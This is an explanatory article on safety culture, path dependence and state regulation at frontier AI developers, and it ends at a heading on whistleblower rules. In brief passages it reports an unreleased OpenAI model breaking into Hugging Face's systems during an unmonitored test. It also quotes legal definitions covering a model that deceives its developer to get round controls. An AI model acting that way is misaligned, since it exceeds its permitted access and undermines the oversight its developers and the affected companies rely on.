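# Safety culture and internal governance at frontier AI developers, and how early choices affect later decisions

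## What are safety culture and internal governance at an AI company?

Safety culture is the shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's daily decisions. Internal governance is the roles, committees, written rules and reporting lines a company uses to make and check its decisions. Both matter at the companies that build the most capable AI systems because these companies make most of their own safety decisions, including what to test, when to release a model, whom to tell about a problem and when to stop. Two broad explanations for their choices are each company's history, meaning its founders, first employees and early habits, and the competition and financial pressure they all face now. If the second explanation is right, a company with a different past would behave in much the same way. Most of the vocabulary for weighing these explanations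 comes from nuclear engineers and organisational psychologists, who developed it long before companies began selling access to language models.

### Where the term comes from

The term "safety culture" entered engineering after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of senior experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in its report on the accident that year and made it a basic principle of management in a 1988 report. Both reports left the meaning largely open, so plant operators had no way to tell whether they had a safety culture. INSAG tried to clarify the meaning in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also called INSAG-4, which defines the term as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures that, "as an overriding priority",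 nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

The wording covers organisations as well as individuals, so a plant full of conscientious operators can still have a poor safety culture if nobody gives them time or authority. It also means giving each issue the attention it merits, rather than applying maximal caution to everything. INSAG also held that good procedures are "not fully adequate" when people carry them out mechanically. Staff need what the group called a questioning attitude, the habit of asking before a task what could go wrong and whether anything is unusual that day. INSAG expected every operator to reply that it already did all this, so the group added a long appendix of questions for self-examination, such as whether staff follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method is available.

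RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide for the British rail industry, lists several other definitions, including the Confederation of British Industry's from 1990, "The way we do things around here". The IAEA has since dropped the reference to nuclear plants from its own definition. Its 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), covers protection and safety in general. In AI, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that regulators require developers to show that their risks stay below set limits. It listed safety culture as evidence a developer could offer, along with information security and emergency response. The concept does not transfer exactly to AI, since INSAG wrote for plants that already worked under a nuclear regulator.

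### Three levels of culture

INSAG wanted outward signs by which to judge something intangible. In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (1984), the psychologist Edgar Schein had already considered how far such signs can be trusted, and argued that one must look below what is visible in an organisation to understand it. The later version of his model, in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), has three levels, which differ in how easily an outsider can see them.

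Schein calls the surface level of culture artifacts, meaning everything a newcomer can see or hear, such as routines, ceremonies, charters and organisation charts. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), recommends which safeguards a new model needs. Anyone can read that the group exists, but it is harder to tell how much its recommendations count in an argument with the product team. Schein warns that artifacts are easy to observe but very hard to decipher. He gives the example of the Egyptians and the Maya, who both built pyramids but meant different things by them.

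Stated values ("espoused beliefs and values" in Schein's terms) are the level beneath artifacts, and are what members say they care about. One example is "We build for safety at every step", from the opening of OpenAI's framework. A stated value may describe what people do or only what they hope to do, or it may be a rationalisation. Schein (2014), in a draft for an IAEA meeting, gives a case from medicine in which a sincere stated value did not govern what people did. Doctors knew that hand washing between patients mattered, but rules and persuasion had not got enough of them to do it. When asked why, they cited inconvenience and lost time, and hospitals installed washing points that were easy to reach.

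The deepest level consists of basic assumptions that members no longer notice or debate. Nobody writes these down, so outsiders can rarely document one at an AI company, though an accident sometimes reveals a possible example. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If staff took for granted that a model still under test needs no close monitoring, that was an assumption in Schein's sense. But outsiders couldn't distinguish such an assumption from a single wrong estimate that staff had openly discussed.

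Assumptions begin as somebody's proposal. In Schein's example, a manager with falling sales says the firm must advertise more. The group tries it, sales recover, and after enough repetitions people forget they were ever unsure. Schein adds that some beliefs cannot be checked against results in this way, and that a group confirms them only by agreeing among themselves. Beliefs about rare disasters seem to be of this kind. A company that skips a safety test and suffers no harm has learned almost nothing about whether it needed the test, though its staff may well feel they have.

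### Climate and governance

Safety climate is what employees say in surveys about how their company currently treats safety. Some writers use "climate" and "culture" interchangeably, but Schein places climate among the artifacts, as a product of the underlying assumptions. The distinction matters when interpreting surveys. If nine in ten employees of an AI company agree that managers take safety seriously, they may be right. It is also possible that those who disagreed have left, or that nobody at the company has seen what taking safety seriously looks like elsewhere. A climate score can also change within weeks, after a postponed launch or a round of dismissals, while the assumptions stay the same.

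Governance is harder to separate from culture, since committees and reporting lines are themselves artifacts of culture. INSAG counted both as safety culture, with the framework that management sets up as one component and the response of staff to it as the other. For AI companies it is more useful to distinguish the two, because a board can quickly change a company's governance but not its culture. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn engineers against treating culture like an operating system they can install. They argue that culture affects which safety actions people see as available and legitimate, but whether anyone acts depends on authority and incentives. A company may therefore have a committee with full power to block a launch but no member willing to use it, or worried staff but no such committee.

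### Frontier developers and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law, defines the term more precisely as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, but a company can estimate it before training starts. The legislature told a state department to reconsider the definitions every year.

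Five such companies have attracted most of the attention. OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London and makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that outsiders could download and run. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok.

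Much of what outsiders know about safety decisions at these companies comes from two kinds of document. One is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required tests and safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, says that developers specify in advance which capabilities are worrying and how test results will bear on decisions about development and release. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, notes that 16 companies signed frontier safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and that if-then commitments of this kind rely on accurate tests.

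OpenAI's April 2025 version, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting, is an example of such a policy. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole hacking operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, and must halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

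A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers began publishing system cards voluntarily, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish some of this information with each new model. They must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and they can do so in a system card. The same law requires these companies to publish and follow a framework that describes their "internal governance practices", but does not prescribe those practices. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for such legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

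### A release decision, worked through

Imagine a company whose framework requires testers to set each new model 40 difficult hacking tasks. If the model solves 20 or more, the company may not release it without extra safeguards. The latest model solves 19. The launch is in five days, and a fuller test with 160 new tasks would take two weeks.

Under the written rules, the company may launch because the score of 19 is below 20. The rules also specify who decides (for example, a safety committee recommends and the chief executive approves) and require the score to appear in the system card. Someone who had read only these documents could be confident that the launch is permitted, but couldn't tell whether it will happen.

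The score is an estimate. If the 40 tasks are a fair sample, its standard error is √(0.475 × 0.525 / 40), or about 8 percentage points, and a rough 95 per cent range for the model's true success rate is 32 to 63 per cent. Someone who started with no opinion about that rate should now think there is a little over a one in three chance that it exceeds one half. Running the 160 extra tasks would reduce the standard error to about 3.5 points. Whoever wrote the rule set a threshold without a margin for this uncertainty.

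Suppose also that two of the 21 failures came from a crash in the testing software. At one company, the tester writes "below threshold", as testers there always do. The committee meets for twenty minutes without discussing the crash, and the company releases the model on time. At another company with the same rules, the tester would be embarrassed to leave the crash out. Her colleagues regard a score this close as a reason to test again, and the head of product reluctantly postpones the release. Nobody at either company has broken a rule. The rules also permit, but don't require, intermediate steps such as switching on the extra safeguards anyway or starting with a few trusted customers.

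What managers do next affects what staff regard as normal. In its appendix, INSAG asks whether managers use a delay for safety reasons to show that safety comes first, and whether they remind staff in busy periods that haste and shortcuts are inappropriate. Permission to object is not enough, however. According to Kroll and colleagues, the difference depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, instead of debating it again each time. The company could put such an agreement in writing, for instance by requiring a retest whenever a score falls within ten points of the threshold. That rule would settle this case, but the same difficulty would arise with a model that scored eleven points below the threshold.

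Real frameworks leave more to judgement than the invented one does. OpenAI states its thresholds in words, so someone has to decide which test score shows that a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the policy contains almost nothing about the tests themselves. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releases partly by arguing that a model's risk does not exceed a certain level, the kind of argument that a score just under a threshold supports least.

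OpenAI faced a case of this kind in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it "cannot rule out" that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused work on the model. After further tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI treated doubt as a reason to stop, as the more careful of the two invented companies would have done. But it did so under heavy scrutiny, within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, when underestimating Astra's capabilities could have seriously harmed the company. Its caution could therefore reflect either its own habits or the pressure it was under at the time.

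## How can early choices fix what an organisation does later?

If a company's past governs what it does now, some mechanism must carry its early choices forward after the people and circumstances have changed. Sociologists, economists and psychologists have proposed several such mechanisms. Some would apply to every organisation and others only under particular conditions.

### Imprinting

The oldest of these ideas comes from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. In *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), he observed that organisations of the same kind tend to be founded in bursts and to keep the form that was usual when they were founded. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, industries older than the factory, such as farming and retailing, still relied more on unpaid family labour than newer industries did. Stinchcombe suggested that an old form might survive because it is still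 the most efficient, because the organisation faces too little competition to suffer for keeping it, or because traditions and vested interests protect it.

Organisation theorists use the term imprinting for the lasting mark that the conditions of an organisation's founding leave on its structure and habits. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined the idea more tightly in a 2013 review, *Imprinting*. In their account, an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to influence, and keeps them after the surroundings change. They allowed for further sensitive periods after the founding. A research laboratory might go through one when it launches its first mass-market product. Allowing for later periods is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any turning point can be called a sensitive period in hindsight.

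Knowledge of how a founder's mark, or imprint, passes to an organisation is still limited, according to Becker's *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting* (2025). In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips studied how the imprint developed through the actions of the remaining members in a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

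Economists approached this question by studying technology. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David asked why the QWERTY keyboard had survived for a century although, he believed, better layouts existed. Typists learned the layout that most machines had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use, so each choice gave others more reason to choose QWERTY. W. Brian Arthur (1989) formally modelled two competing technologies, each of which becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, an effect he called increasing returns. In this model, a few chance early adoptions can decide which technology takes the whole market.

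Path dependence, in this sense, is a process in which early events change which outcomes are likely later, because each step makes some next steps cheaper or more natural. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, complained that management scholars used the term for any influence of the past, which makes it close to a truism. They adapted the economists' idea to single organisations and divided the process into three phases:

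- **Preformation.** Many options are open, though existing routines and culture already make some likelier than others. Somebody makes a choice whose consequences nobody can foresee.
- **Formation.** The choice sets off a self-reinforcing process. Repeating it pays better each time, and the alternatives become harder to reach.
- **Lock-in.** One pattern dominates. Members can vary how they carry it out, within a corridor, but they can no longer easily leave it, even for something better.

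The early choice that fixes later ones can be large and deliberate. Sydow and colleagues point out that the crucial step in the contest between video formats came when Matsushita, which backed VHS, made an agreement with the major Hollywood studios to supply films.

They name four mechanisms that can drive the formation phase. A hypothetical AI company that has begun to release models quickly could experience all four. Coordination effects arise when the sales, engineering and press teams all plan around a six-week release cycle, so a team that wants ten weeks disrupts the others. Complementarity effects arise when practices are more useful together than apart, as quick releases and rapid collection of user complaints might be. Learning effects arise as staff become very good at repairing models after launch but stay mediocre at running long tests before it. Adaptive expectations lead people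 to support the practice they expect their colleagues to support, partly because they fear looking like outsiders.

An imprinted pattern is there from the start, while a path-dependent one emerges from later steps and may do so without anyone intending it. A founder who wants caution and hires for it leaves an imprint. A laboratory follows a path if it releases a demonstration to gather feedback, finds that customers want it, and five years later cannot imagine delaying a launch. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) later stressed, in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, that most decisions and routines never become path dependent, and that those which do often serve the organisation well until circumstances change. They cite Polaroid and Kodak, whose skills had suited film photography but which failed to master digital photography.

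A company should find it easier to leave an established path than an industry would because, unlike a market, it has managers who can give orders. Sydow and colleagues think that orders alone usually fail, because informal habits keep reinforcing the old pattern. In a computer simulation by Obschonka, an organisation escaped lock-in only after a shock from outside, and the shock worked better when the organisation's members still differed from one another.

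### An urn of precedents

A simple model from probability theory, the Pólya urn, shows how copying can turn early luck into a lasting pattern. An urn holds balls of two colours. Someone repeatedly draws one at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The balls can represent a company's past release decisions, starting with one "fast" and one "cautious" precedent. For each new AI model, staff pick a past decision at random and repeat it, which adds another precedent of the same kind.

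Suppose the first three draws are all fast. The chance of this is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, so a quarter of such companies would begin this way by luck alone. The company now has four fast precedents and one cautious one, and its next decision has an 80 per cent chance of being fast.

The expected share of fast decisions then stays at 80 per cent for good. If *f* of the *n* precedents are fast, one more decision raises the expected number of fast ones to *f* + *f*/*n*, out of *n* + 1. Dividing gives

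(*f* + *f*/*n*) / (*n* + 1) = *f*/*n*,

which is the share the company already had. An individual company will settle at some particular share, which may be well above or below 80 per cent. Starting from four fast and one cautious, the long-run share *x* follows a beta distribution with density 4*x*³, so the probability that it ends below one half is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Fast ends in the majority with probability 15/16, about 94 per cent.

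Suppose instead that staff toss a fair coin for each release and ignore precedent. Three fast decisions in a row are again unremarkable, with a probability of one in eight, but they don't affect later decisions. After 1,000 more tosses, the expected total is 503 fast decisions out of 1,003, and the share gets closer to one half as the tosses continue.

The urn also shows why it helps to correct an imbalance early. Three deliberately cautious decisions restore the balance at four to one, but it takes 60 at 80 to 20, even though the proportions are the same.

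In this version, however, neither kind of decision ever stops completely. Lock-in needs stronger copying. If staff weighted each kind of precedent by the square of its number, the company with four fast decisions and one cautious one would choose fast next time with probability 16/17, and in the long run one kind of decision would stop completely. Sydow and colleagues caution that when Arthur uses the urn, the experimenter builds in the reinforcement from the beginning. At a real company, it is disputed whether staff copy precedent at all.

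### Who joins and who leaves

A company can also preserve a pattern through its choice of people. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations hire applicants who seem to fit, and employees leave if they turn out not to fit. The founders' goals start the cycle. Over time the staff become more alike, even if nobody changes their mind.

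Schneider and colleagues tested part of this in 1998 using personality data on about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. They found that managers within an organisation resembled one another more than they would by chance. This supports the claim about similarity but does not show how much of it comes from hiring and how much from departures. The study also did not measure opinions about risk, which matter more here than personality.

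Even modest differences in departure rates add up. Suppose half of a company's staff want slower releases. If 30 per cent of that half leave each year, compared with 10 per cent of the others, and nobody replaces them, the share who want slower releases falls from 50 to 32 per cent in three years. The company's safety-climate score could rise as a result.

Attrition can also entrench a shift away from a company's early culture. Once a cautious company starts rushing decisions, the employees who most valued caution have the most reason to leave, so the next rushed decision meets less resistance. Schneider's cycle therefore predicts that staff will come to agree with whatever the company currently does, which may be far from what its founders wanted.

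### What happened to firms that changed their model

The best statistical evidence on founders' influence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from 1994 to 2001. Most were no more than ten years old when the researchers first visited, and all had at least ten employees. The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive a parallel question. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), an early paper from the project, examined how the founders' models shaped personnel management at the first 100 firms.

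The answers differed on what would bind employees to the firm, how it would choose them, and how it would coordinate their work. Five of the 36 possible combinations stood out. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) includes both a founder's and a chief executive's model for 156 of the 177 independent firms in its sample.

| Founder's model | What binds staff | Basis for hiring | Means of control | Firms | Chief executive had the same model |
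|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Belonging, or "love" | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |

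The other 70 founders had mixed models. The founder's original model predicted how much administration a firm had years later, while the current chief executive's model did not, which looks very much like an imprint.

Just under half of the firms had changed on at least one of the three dimensions. Of the 154 firms in the survival analysis, 28 failed, meaning that they disbanded, vanished or sold themselves in distress. Changing the model roughly tripled the rate of failure. This estimate is imprecise because so few firms failed, and the published z-score implies a 95 per cent range from about 1.2 times to 9 times. Hiring an outsider as chief executive without changing the model had no appreciable effect on the failure rate. None of the 11 firms with a commitment founder failed.

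Changing the model did not significantly affect a firm's chance of going public. But among the 42 firms that went public after joining the sample, those that had changed their model without bringing in an outside chief executive grew about 5 per cent a month more slowly in market value than those that had kept it. Over three years, that gap would make a firm with a stable model worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that had changed (1.05³⁶). If an outsider had also taken over as chief executive, the monthly gap was 3 per cent, which compounds to a factor of about 2.9. Both multiples are extrapolations from a small group of firms during the dot-com boom and bust.

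The mechanism seems to involve people leaving. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used annual turnover figures from 101 of the firms, which lost an average of 13 per cent of their staff each year. Turnover was higher in firms that had changed their model, particularly among long-serving employees, whom the paper describes as a disenchanted old guard. The paper reports a gap of 3.9 percentage points between firms that kept their model and firms that changed all three dimensions. But the regression predicted the square root of turnover, and the 3.9 comes from squaring the difference between the two predicted roots. Squaring each prediction before subtracting gives a gap of about 14 points.

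These comparisons are observational. Baron and colleagues could not date the changes of model, so high turnover may have caused some of the changes rather than resulted from them. The 2006 analysis partly avoids this problem by looking only at what happened after the interviews, but a hidden weakness could still have caused both the change and the failure. Outside pressure also prompted some of the changes. According to Rigoglioso (2007), founders and chief executives told the project that investors had sometimes pushed them towards tighter controls, particularly when money was short. Eight founders had a bureaucratic model, compared with 26 later chief executives, so firms with different pasts did partly converge. But 12 of the 49 engineering firms became bureaucracies, while none of the commitment firms did. A firm's original model apparently affected how it responded to pressures that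 many firms shared.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The Stanford project studied how firms treat employees. The classic case for safety standards is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings were too cold and stiff to seal it.

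Engineers first found O-ring erosion after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design was not supposed to let gas reach the O-rings at all. They studied the erosion, judged that enough of the ring remained, and recommended flying again. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 flights before the Challenger disaster, and on seven of those flights the O-rings in the main joints showed heat damage. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint and eroded the backup behind it. NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight that followed.

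In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced these decisions through NASA's records and interviews. She concluded that managers had mostly followed safety rules, although she had expected to find them knowingly breaking them. Each time, engineers noticed a danger sign, reported it, analysed it and declared the risk acceptable. The shuttle then flew safely, and the damage they had accepted became the baseline for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. The process resembles the urn because each acceptance of damage set a precedent for the next.

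The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, criticised NASA's argument that a ring had a safety factor of three because gas had eaten only a third of the way through it. He argued that the ring should not have eroded at all, so once it did, it had no safety factor. *Reflections on safety*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI site by a former spacecraft test engineer, applies his criticism to AI developers and quotes his summary of the error: "The acceptance and success of these flights is taken as evidence of safety."

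The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss before the accident were weak evidence that it was safe. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at 1 in 100,000, and engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the probability of 24 flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent. If the managers were right, it was almost 100 per cent, which is less than 1.3 times as high. Over the whole programme, NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.

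Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, criticised Vaughan's account in 1999, arguing that talk of culture conceals an exercise of power, in which managers with a schedule to keep overruled engineers who objected. Events the night before the launch support his view. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather, NASA managers pushed back, and Thiokol's managers then approved the launch. At least some of the engineers, then, had not come to see the danger as normal. In Vaughan's defence, the same engineers had accepted earlier damage and had little data to justify a new temperature limit. She also counted schedule pressure among the causes, as something people at NASA had come to take for granted.

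Another weakness is that Vaughan began with a disaster. Engineers in every complex project accept some anomalies, and most never kill anyone. To judge how dangerous the habit is, we would also need to study cases in which people accepted a deviation and turned out to be right. Saying after an accident that an AI company had "normalised" a risk explains little unless the company's records show that it relaxed its standard step by step beforehand.

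### The case against history

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made the best-known criticism of path dependence. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the evidence that the QWERTY keyboard was inferior and found it poor. Much of it came from wartime navy tests in which August Dvorak, who had patented the rival layout, seemed to have been involved, while a 1956 government study found no benefit from retraining typists. In 1995 they set out a general objection. They accepted that early choices often persist harmlessly, as when a country drives on the left, and that people often regret choices that were sensible at the time. But they doubted that people frequently keep an arrangement they know to be worse when they could replace it at a reasonable cost, since whoever organised the switch could profit from it.

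Sydow and colleagues dismiss this objection as an attempt to reduce path dependence to a negligible curiosity, though they too regard path dependence as the exception. The objection also applies poorly to a safety decision such as ending a habit of hasty releases. The company bears the cost of the delay, while much of the benefit of an avoided accident goes to the public, so nobody stands to make much money by correcting the habit. By the same reasoning, cautious habits are less secure, because somebody can profit by ending them if they cost sales.

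Financial pressure of this kind underlies the common-incentives explanation, the main rival to explanations based on history. Interconnects' 2024 essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* argued that the leading AI laboratories were moving towards the norms of big technology companies because they had to pay for their next models, and that their cultures had not changed. To raise about $100 billion, a laboratory must either look normal to traditional investors or belong to a company that already has the money. The essay acknowledged that Anthropic was still more sensitive to safety concerns than its competitors, but said the same tensions would inevitably surface there.

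Present incentives explain part of what a company does, since one that cannot pay for computing power will not stay at the frontier, whatever its founders believed. Early choices also help create those incentives. A laboratory's early decision to train very large models commits it to raising large sums, and its early choice of investors determines who can later press for revenue. Some of what looks like common pressure may therefore result from similar choices at several companies. But staff may also describe as "our culture" a practice that any company in their position would have adopted.

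### Three tests for the company record

Comparing companies under the same pressures can help show whether their histories shaped their later decisions. One company's record cannot show this, because a run of 80 per cent fast decisions could come from the company copying its own past decisions or from a market that makes each decision fast with probability 80 per cent, whatever came before. If five companies each began with one fast and one cautious precedent, and each new decision copied a randomly chosen earlier one at the same company, their long-run shares of fast decisions would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. The gap between the highest and lowest shares would average 67 points. If the market instead made each decision fast with probability 80 per cent, all five shares would end up near 80 per cent. Real companies face different pressures, since Google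 DeepMind and Meta's AI teams can draw on a profitable parent's money, and xAI began years after its rivals. The most useful comparisons are therefore of how several companies responded to the same event, such as a rival's launch or a new law.

One way to test whether a practice continues out of habit is to see whether it outlasts its original reason. Suppose a laboratory publishes its research to recruit academics. If it keeps publishing once recruits come for the salary and rivals are copying the results, habit is a plausible explanation. If it stops within months, the practice was probably serving a purpose all along. The test requires evidence from the time of why the laboratory began publishing, because people readily reinterpret their early motives to fit what happened later.

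Changing early patterns apparently led to departures and failures at the Stanford firms. If an AI company can drop a safety practice in an afternoon and nobody resigns, argues or has to relearn a job, the practice was barely embedded in the organisation. Resignations, retraining and tests that staff must rebuild from scratch are signs that the old pattern was embedded. Sales lost to a faster rival are instead evidence that common incentives explain the company's behaviour, because present competition imposes those losses on any company that slows down.

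## Why does culture matter more where the law leaves decisions to staff?

A company's habits can affect a safety decision only if the law leaves the company a choice, and the less the law specifies, the more its effect depends on the judgement of the staff who apply it. If a law banned the release of any model that solves 20 of 40 specified hacking tasks, careless and careful companies would face the same limit. If the law instead told each company to set its own limit, staff would choose the tasks, the number and what to do about a score just below the limit, probably in whatever way they were used to.

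Culture influences a company's decisions most where the law requires little and competitive pressure is weak. Suppose that, without either constraint, one company's culture would lead it to test each new model for 2 days and another's for 12. A legal minimum of 7 days would raise the first company to 7 and leave the second at 12, cutting the difference from 10 days to 5. A minimum of 14 days would remove it. Competition also narrows the difference, by limiting how long the more cautious company can test. If there were no legal minimum, a third company did no testing, and customers would wait only 4 days longer for a rival's model, the cautious company would stop at 4 days, only 2 more than the first.

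### Regulation through a company's own plans

Most law on frontier AI is management-based regulation, one of three types described by Coglianese and Lazer (2003). *Management-Based Regulation* sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules specify how a firm must act, for instance what equipment it must use. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on emissions. Management-based rules apply to planning. The firm must study its own hazards and write its own plan for controlling them, and the state checks that the plan exists and, in some versions, that the firm follows it. This approach moves discretion from the regulator to the firm (Coglianese and Lazer, 2001).

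One of their cases is meat and poultry inspection. American inspectors had traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors to identify every point in their process where they could control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it, and correct the process when it exceeded the limit. Inspectors can read the records and take samples, but they do not approve a processor's plan in advance.

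Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits industries where the government cannot cheaply measure the harm it wants to prevent, and where firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one prescribed technique to work. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Catastrophes are too rare for regulators to measure risk by counting them, and a test that suited last year's models may be too easy for this year's. Companies also know more about their models than officials do, and their staff may be more willing to accept rules the company wrote.

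Under this approach, Coglianese and Lazer warn, firms "will likely not implement costly plans" in ways that serve the public unless the regulator can make them take the public goal seriously and carry out their plans. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to follow or publish the plan. Food inspectors can test a sample for bacteria, but nobody has an equally direct test for whether an AI company's plan has made a catastrophe less likely.

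### Three American state laws

California's transparency law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to have a framework covering ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews safeguards before a release, and protects unreleased models from theft. The company decides the content, because the law contains no thresholds, required tests, or level of risk at which a company must stop. A State Assembly committee analysis called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

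A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in under 18 hours. Because the fine is for broken promises, a company that promises more can be fined for more. The company whose framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 20 of 40 hacking tasks would violate the law if a model solved 22 and it launched the model without them. If it first raised its limit to 25, it apparently would not, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Rivals and journalists could then at least see the change. But the law does not determine whether anyone at the company would suggest the change, or whether colleagues would object.

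Staff must also judge which events to report. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", a term that all three state laws define in nearly the same way. It covers:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
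- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

This list does not cover many near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a model broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, its developer might not have to report it.

New York's law gives companies somewhat less discretion. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations to implement the act. Officials could therefore narrow companies' discretion without a new law, although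 the extra powers the act specifies concern reporting and publication rather than safety thresholds. New York's office must also agree to any departure from quarterly reports on risks from models a company uses internally, whereas California lets the company set its own timetable.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as the law's main addition to earlier rules, which rely on what developers write about themselves. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and assess its internal controls, including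 the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. An auditor who took that phrase seriously would ask whether the head of safety could delay a launch in practice. The audit does not cover whether the company chose sensible thresholds.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
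| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Developers sell the same models across the country, so the three laws together form a de facto national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

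### What the whistleblower rules protect

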